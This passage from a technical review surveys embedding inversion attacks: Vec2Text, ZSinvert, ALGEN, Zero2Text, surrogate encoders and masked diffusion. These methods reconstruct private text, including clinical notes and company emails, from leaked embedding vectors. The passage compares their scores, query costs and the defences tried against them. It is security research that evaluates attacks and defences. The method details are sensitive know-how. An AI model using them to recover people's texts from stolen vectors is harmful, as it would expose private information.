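The table compares the F1 scores of both methods with those of the network, described earlier, that learns from queries alone to predict one word at a time:

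| Encoder | Direct search | Linear map and word search | Trained network, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 56.7 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| Three-layer transformer | 35.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| BERT | 0.9 | 49.7 | 59.8 |
| ALBERT | 3.1 | 62.3 | 74.3 |

The direct search on BERT missed words that the other two methods recovered from the same vectors. The linear map makes little use of the weights, since it needs only the table of word vectors and ordinary queries, and its gradients never pass through the encoder's layers. On three of the four encoders, the attacker without weights did best. An attacker with the weights could train the same network, so having them is never a disadvantage, but they added little in this experiment.

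A leaked parameter gradient helps an attacker far more than knowing the encoder's weights. On single short sentences with BERT, DLG, the simplest gradient-matching attack, had a ROUGE-1 of 59.3, and LAMP had 89.6. Like the direct search, both attacks used the model's weights and input gradients, so the main difference is what leaked. The tests used different sentences, and the gradients came from BERT as a classifier, but that hardly explains the gap between the direct search's 0.9 and DLG's 59.3. The weights help the attacker search for text that matches a single target, the embedding at the top of the network, whereas a parameter gradient provides a target at every layer.

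### Recovering image captions from CLIP

A newer search did better on a deep encoder, but still recovered less than half of the words. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) embedded 100 captions from the image collection MS-COCO with a CLIP text encoder and tried to recover them. Their search starts with random tokens as a guess and uses input gradients to increase the cosine similarity between the guess's embedding and the leaked one.

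They tested three CLIP text encoders, each in its original version and in a robust version, which they had fine-tuned so that changing one character barely moves a caption's embedding:

| Text encoder | Cosine | Word recall (%) | Token recall (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, original | 0.89 | 34.4 | 38.9 | 8.3 |
| ViT-L/14, robust | 0.95 | 46.4 | 52.0 | 12.2 |
| ViT-H/14, original | 0.86 | 33.5 | 34.1 | 8.9 |
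| ViT-H/14, robust | 0.93 | 49.0 | 50.3 | 13.7 |
| ViT-g/14, original | 0.94 | 43.7 | 48.1 | 5.6 |
| ViT-g/14, robust | 0.96 | 54.8 | 60.6 | 12.2 |

Word and token recall measure the share of the original's words or tokens that appear anywhere in the guess. Neither penalises wrong words, so both are more lenient than F1. The low BLEU scores show that the words are mostly in the wrong order. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's known tendency to treat a caption as an unordered collection of words.

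The correct caption would have a cosine of 1, so an attacker would notice that the searches usually stopped short of the target. Results from the robust encoders also suggest that the search is what limits recovery. These encoders should record less about exact spelling than the originals do, yet the attack recovered 11 to 16 percentage points more of the words from them, probably because their embeddings change more smoothly as the guess changes, which makes the input gradients a better guide. Researchers had already found the same effect in robust image encoders. An encoder can therefore store slightly less about a text and still be easier to invert.

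### ZSinvert: queries without a trained inverter

Vec2Text needs a new inverter for every encoder, and training each one takes days and millions of queries. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, an attack that replaces the inverter with an ordinary language model and a beam search. ZSinvert builds text from left to right. At each step, the language model extends each of 30 partial texts with its 30 most likely next tokens. The attacker embeds all 900 extended texts and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the stolen vector.

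At first the attacker knows nothing about the text's subject, so the language model starts from the prompt "tell me a story". The best result then goes into a second prompt for a similar sentence, and the search runs again. A separate correction model predicts the original text from the results so far, without using the stolen vector, and its prediction becomes the starting point for the next round. Zhang and colleagues trained the correction model in ten minutes on reconstructions of only 400 documents from one encoder, Contriever, and used it unchanged for three other encoders.

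On web passages of 32 tokens, the scores before and after the final correction were:

| Encoder | Token F1, before | Token F1, after | Cosine, before | Cosine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 31.8 | 54.4 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 23.0 | 50.4 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Contriever | 59.0 | 59.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GTE | 38.1 | 52.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The correction brings the words closer to the original text but moves the embedding further from the original embedding. With Vec2Text, a higher cosine similarity generally meant a better text. ZSinvert selects every token for its effect on the cosine, which favours odd strings of related words that happen to have the right embedding. An attacker who picked the result with the highest cosine would often pick the one with fewer correct words.

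ZSinvert needs fewer queries than Vec2Text for up to about 20 texts and more after that, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as needing far fewer. At 900 candidates per token, a search for a 32-token text takes about 28,000 queries, so the nine rounds in this test take about 250,000 per text. Vec2Text needs some five million queries to train and then at most 3,200 per text. At the 2023 price of OpenAI's encoder, ZSinvert's queries would cost roughly 40 cents per text, compared with about one cent for a trained Vec2Text. ZSinvert suits an attacker who wants a few particular texts, or who has vectors from many different encoders, better than one who wants to read a whole database.

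The noise level that ruined Vec2Text's reconstructions has almost no effect on ZSinvert. For GTR, token F1 was 52.3 at a noise level of 0.001 and 53.8 at 0.01. This noise hides the small differences between nearly identical sentences, but ZSinvert's guesses are seldom close enough to the original for those differences to matter. At 0.1, where document search no longer works, token F1 was still between 30 and 38 across the four encoders. Some of that probably comes from common words, which almost any English guess shares with the original.

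Common words may also explain why text length had little effect on token F1. With Contriever, token F1 was 52.4 for texts of 16 tokens and 52.8 for texts of 128, although the cosine fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Longer texts contain more common words that a guess can get right by chance.

### Zero2Text and ALGEN: mapping one embedding space onto another

Two encoders give the same text different vectors, but both place texts with similar meanings close together, so a linear map can often approximately translate one encoder's vectors into the other's. This lets an attacker develop much of the inversion attack on their own encoder.

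Zero2Text, which Kim and colleagues published in 2026, learns such a map during the attack. As *Embedding Inference Attack* describes it, a language model proposes candidate sentences, and the attacker embeds them locally and uses the map to predict their vectors in the victim's space. The candidates whose predicted vectors are closest to the stolen one go forward. Each reply from the victim's encoder provides another pair of vectors for refining the map by ridge regression, which minimises

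‖AW − V‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here the rows of A are the local vectors of the texts queried so far, the rows of V are the victim's vectors for the same texts, and W is the map. The second term keeps W stable while there are only a few pairs. The method should need fewer queries than ZSinvert, because the attacker can score most candidates without sending them to the victim's encoder. It needs no leaked texts or prior training. Xiao (2026) reports in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* that the method's ROUGE-L on web passages was 1.8 times that of the attacks it was compared with. Earlier attacks scored poorly under the same conditions, so this ratio shows progress but not how much of a text the attacker recovers.

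Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, use the map in the other direction and need no queries during the attack. The attacker first trains a decoder to write out texts from the embeddings of the attacker's own encoder. This took 150,000 public sentences and three hours on one graphics processor, and the decoder works for any victim. The attacker then needs some leaked pairs, meaning texts together with their vectors from the victim's encoder. If v_i is the victim's vector for leaked text i and a_i is the attacker's own vector for it, the attacker chooses W to minimise

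Σ ‖a_i − v_i W‖²

The attacker fits the matrix W by ordinary least squares, which a computer solves in one step. To read a stolen vector v, the attacker computes vW and passes it to the decoder.

With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN had a ROUGE-L of 45.8 on T5 embeddings, 38.3 on GTR and 41.5 on OpenAI's ada-002. Random vectors scored 7.1. Vec2Text, trained on the same 1,000 pairs, scored below 20 on the encoders Chen and colleagues tested it on, but it was designed to train on millions of pairs. On vectors from the attacker's own encoder, which need no map, ALGEN's decoder scored only 54.2. For T5, the decoder therefore accounted for more of the lost score than the map did, so a better decoder would probably improve the attack.

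Chen and colleagues also write that a single leaked pair is enough for a partly successful attack, with a ROUGE-L of about 10. The algebra makes this doubtful. With one pair, the standard least-squares solution gives

vW = (v · v₁ / ‖v₁‖²) a₁

so every stolen vector becomes a multiple of the same vector a₁. The decoder receives the same direction whatever the secret text was, and can't distinguish a medical note from a football report. A score of 10, compared with 7 for random vectors, probably reflects common words and the general style of the collection. More pairs allow more directions, and with 30 pairs the ROUGE-L was above 20.

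The attack works less well on text unlike the decoder's training data. When the decoder was trained on one collection and tested on web passages from another, ROUGE-L was between 15.3 and 21.8.

An attacker who fits a linear map can also defeat some simple defences. A company might shuffle the entries of all its vectors into the same secret order, but that shuffle is itself a linear map, so an attacker with enough leaked pairs learns to undo it. In a test on short sentences, shuffling lowered ALGEN's ROUGE-L on ada-002 only from 38.2 to 33.9. A secret rotation of the vectors should have the same weakness.

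Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tested works, but their figures indicate that local differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to each vector, does work against their attack. They warn that the attack kept more than a quarter of its ROUGE-L under this defence. On ada-002, though, the remaining scores were between 10.9 and 13.1, about the same as the 12.4 that random vectors scored on the same sentences. The cosine between the mapped vectors and the correct ones was also close to zero. With the weakest privacy setting, classifiers trained on the protected vectors were almost as accurate as before, so the vectors still contain information about meaning, which an attack adapted to the noise might extract.

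### A surrogate in place of queries

A few thousand leaked text-embedding pairs are too few to train a decoder specifically for the victim's encoder. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) therefore build a surrogate from a public encoder followed by a linear layer. They train only the linear layer, aiming to match the victim's vector for each leaked text and reproduce the similarities between texts. The attacker can then embed any number of public texts with the surrogate and use them as additional training data for the decoder.

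If the surrogate's vectors differ systematically from the real ones, the decoder may learn to rely on features that the stolen vectors don't have. Huang and colleagues counter this by training a second network to distinguish real vectors from imitations, and training the surrogate to make the two harder for that network to tell apart.

They tested the attack on ada-002 with 8,000 leaked pairs and compared it with a decoder trained on the leaked pairs alone:

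| Texts | ROUGE-L, leaked pairs alone | ROUGE-L, with surrogate | Similarity of meaning, leaked pairs alone | Similarity of meaning, with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions and answers | 14.3 | 22.3 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Film reviews | 11.3 | 19.9 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| News | 6.1 | 12.7 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

Here "similarity of meaning" is the cosine between the embeddings that a separate encoder, Sentence-BERT, gives the original and the reconstruction. The surrogate helps on every collection, but a ROUGE-L of 13 to 22 means most of the wording is missing or wrong. When the attack targeted Sentence-BERT itself, cutting the leaked pairs from 8,000 to 500 lowered ROUGE-L on the Wikipedia texts from 19.3 to 13.7 and the similarity from 0.49 to 0.20.

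The public texts don't have to resemble the secret ones. With chat messages as the additional data and Sentence-BERT as the victim, ROUGE-L on the Wikipedia texts fell only from 19.3 to 18.0. In a case study on clinical notes from the MIMIC-III database, the attack identified attributes such as age, sex and disease with an accuracy of 80% to 99%. A blind guess at sex is right about half the time, so the accuracy figures for different attributes aren't directly comparable.

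A surrogate is most useful when the victim's encoder is private. If the encoder is public or commercial but the attacker doesn't know which one it is, identifying it may be a better first step. *Embedding Inference Attack* does this for search services whose documents are public. The attacker sends a query, compares the returned documents with those each candidate encoder would have found, and rules out any candidate whose set differs. Odd queries, such as random strings or instructions like "Short answer only", are designed to separate the candidates faster than normal questions. The attack works only if the right encoder is among the candidates. An attacker who already has stolen vectors can narrow the list by counting the entries in each vector. Once they know the encoder and can query it, they can make as many text-embedding pairs as they like.

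### Masked diffusion and EmbeddingGemma

Xiao's own attack, from February 2026, generates text by masked diffusion. It starts with 32 masked positions, and a transformer predicts the token at each one. Each step fills in some or all of the positions, and later steps can mask the least certain tokens again and replace them. The stolen vector influences every prediction, because a small network converts it into scaling factors and offsets for the numbers in each layer.

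The attacker never embeds a guess during the attack, but training the model beforehand takes many queries, much as with Vec2Text. Xiao trained a separate model for each encoder on two million texts and their vectors. An attacker who lost query access after training could still use the model on vectors stolen later.

On vectors from EmbeddingGemma, one of the three encoders tested, the model correctly predicted 78.8% of the tokens in 32-token texts, missing about seven per text. But Xiao measured this on the training data and warns that it may not hold for new texts. The model also filled in the tokens one at a time from left to right, which took 32 steps instead of the eight parallel steps that Xiao presents as the method's advantage.

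The other score for EmbeddingGemma, the average cosine between the reconstruction's embedding and the target, was only 0.62 for one sentence translated into ten languages. The test was very small, but it suggests that the reconstructions were often far from the original. Xiao attributes the gap between this method and Vec2Text to the lack of feedback, since this method never checks whether its output has the right embedding. Vec2Text's results support this explanation, because it recovered far fewer passages exactly without feedback.

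Kalikman and colleagues attacked the same encoder's gradients and got a ROUGE-1 of 72.2 on four unseen texts of 32 tokens each. ROUGE-1 ignores word order. Xiao's 78.8% requires every token to be in the right position, but it comes from texts the model had trained on. Because of these differences, the two figures can't show which leak reveals more. A fair test would run both attacks on the same new texts and score them the same way.

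### What less access costs the attacker

Several of these studies used GTR or ada-002, which allows a rough comparison. The scores in this table measure the overlap of single words (token F1 or ROUGE-1), except for the surrogate attack, which has only a ROUGE-L:

| Attack | Pairs from the victim's encoder | Queries per stolen vector | Score on GTR | Score on ada-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Millions | Up to 3,200 | 99 | 96 |
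| ZSinvert | None | About 250,000 | 54 | not tested |
| ALGEN | 1,000 | None | 42 | 47 |
| Surrogate | 8,000 | None | not tested | 13–22 |

The attacks were tested on different texts, so small differences in their scores mean little. ALGEN's lead over the surrogate attack, for instance, may come from easier texts. But the gap between Vec2Text and the others is too large to explain that way. Even Vec2Text's first guess, which uses no queries during the attack, had a token F1 of 67 on GTR, higher than ZSinvert's final result. Training on millions of pairs therefore seems to help more than making a quarter of a million queries about a single text.

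This also helps explain why having the weights helps an attacker so little. The weights allow unlimited free queries for training an inverter, but a customer of a commercial encoder can buy enough queries to train one for tens of dollars. Beyond that, the weights add only input gradients, which on deep encoders have been a poor guide from a random starting point. Gradients might work better for refining a nearly correct guess, such as the output of Vec2Text, but none of these studies tried that.

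### Recovering the meaning or the exact words

Attacks with less access recover meaning much better than wording. For example, ALGEN inverted the embedding of a French phrase describing an organic compound that contains only carbon, and returned "a chemical compound composed of carbon" in English. Measured by shared words, this output is a near-total failure, although it conveys most of the phrase's meaning. Chen and colleagues therefore translated such outputs back into the original language before scoring them, which raised most of the scores.

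The same difference appears in attacks that get close to the exact text. Elaasar and Lopes scored their Vec2Text reconstructions with BERTScore, which compares tokens by their vectors in a language model, so a synonym gets partial credit. Scores were above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose and every encoder, even where only 8% of the texts were recovered exactly, but between 47 and 68 for short pieces of code. They caution that a high BERTScore doesn't show that names or numbers are correct. Replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday", for example, would hardly lower the score.

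ZSinvert's test on company emails produced the most alarming figures in this group. GPT-4 judged that between 82% and 92% of the reconstructions leaked information about the original, although token F1 was as low as 21.6 for one encoder. One reconstruction was barely grammatical but still revealed that someone had been promoted to managing director. However, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the reconstruction leaked any information at all, so a correct guess at the general subject could be enough for a yes. They didn't report how often GPT-4 answered yes for an unrelated email, so it is hard to tell how much of the rate reflects real leakage.

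Names are a stricter test because they connect a general meaning to a particular person or organisation. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN's F1 was 20 to 24 for named entities overall, 28 to 34 for organisations and 11 to 15 for dates. Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names in clinical notes. An attacker with only leaked pairs might learn from the vector for the sentence about Maria Keller that someone is starting treatment at a clinic, but probably not who or when.
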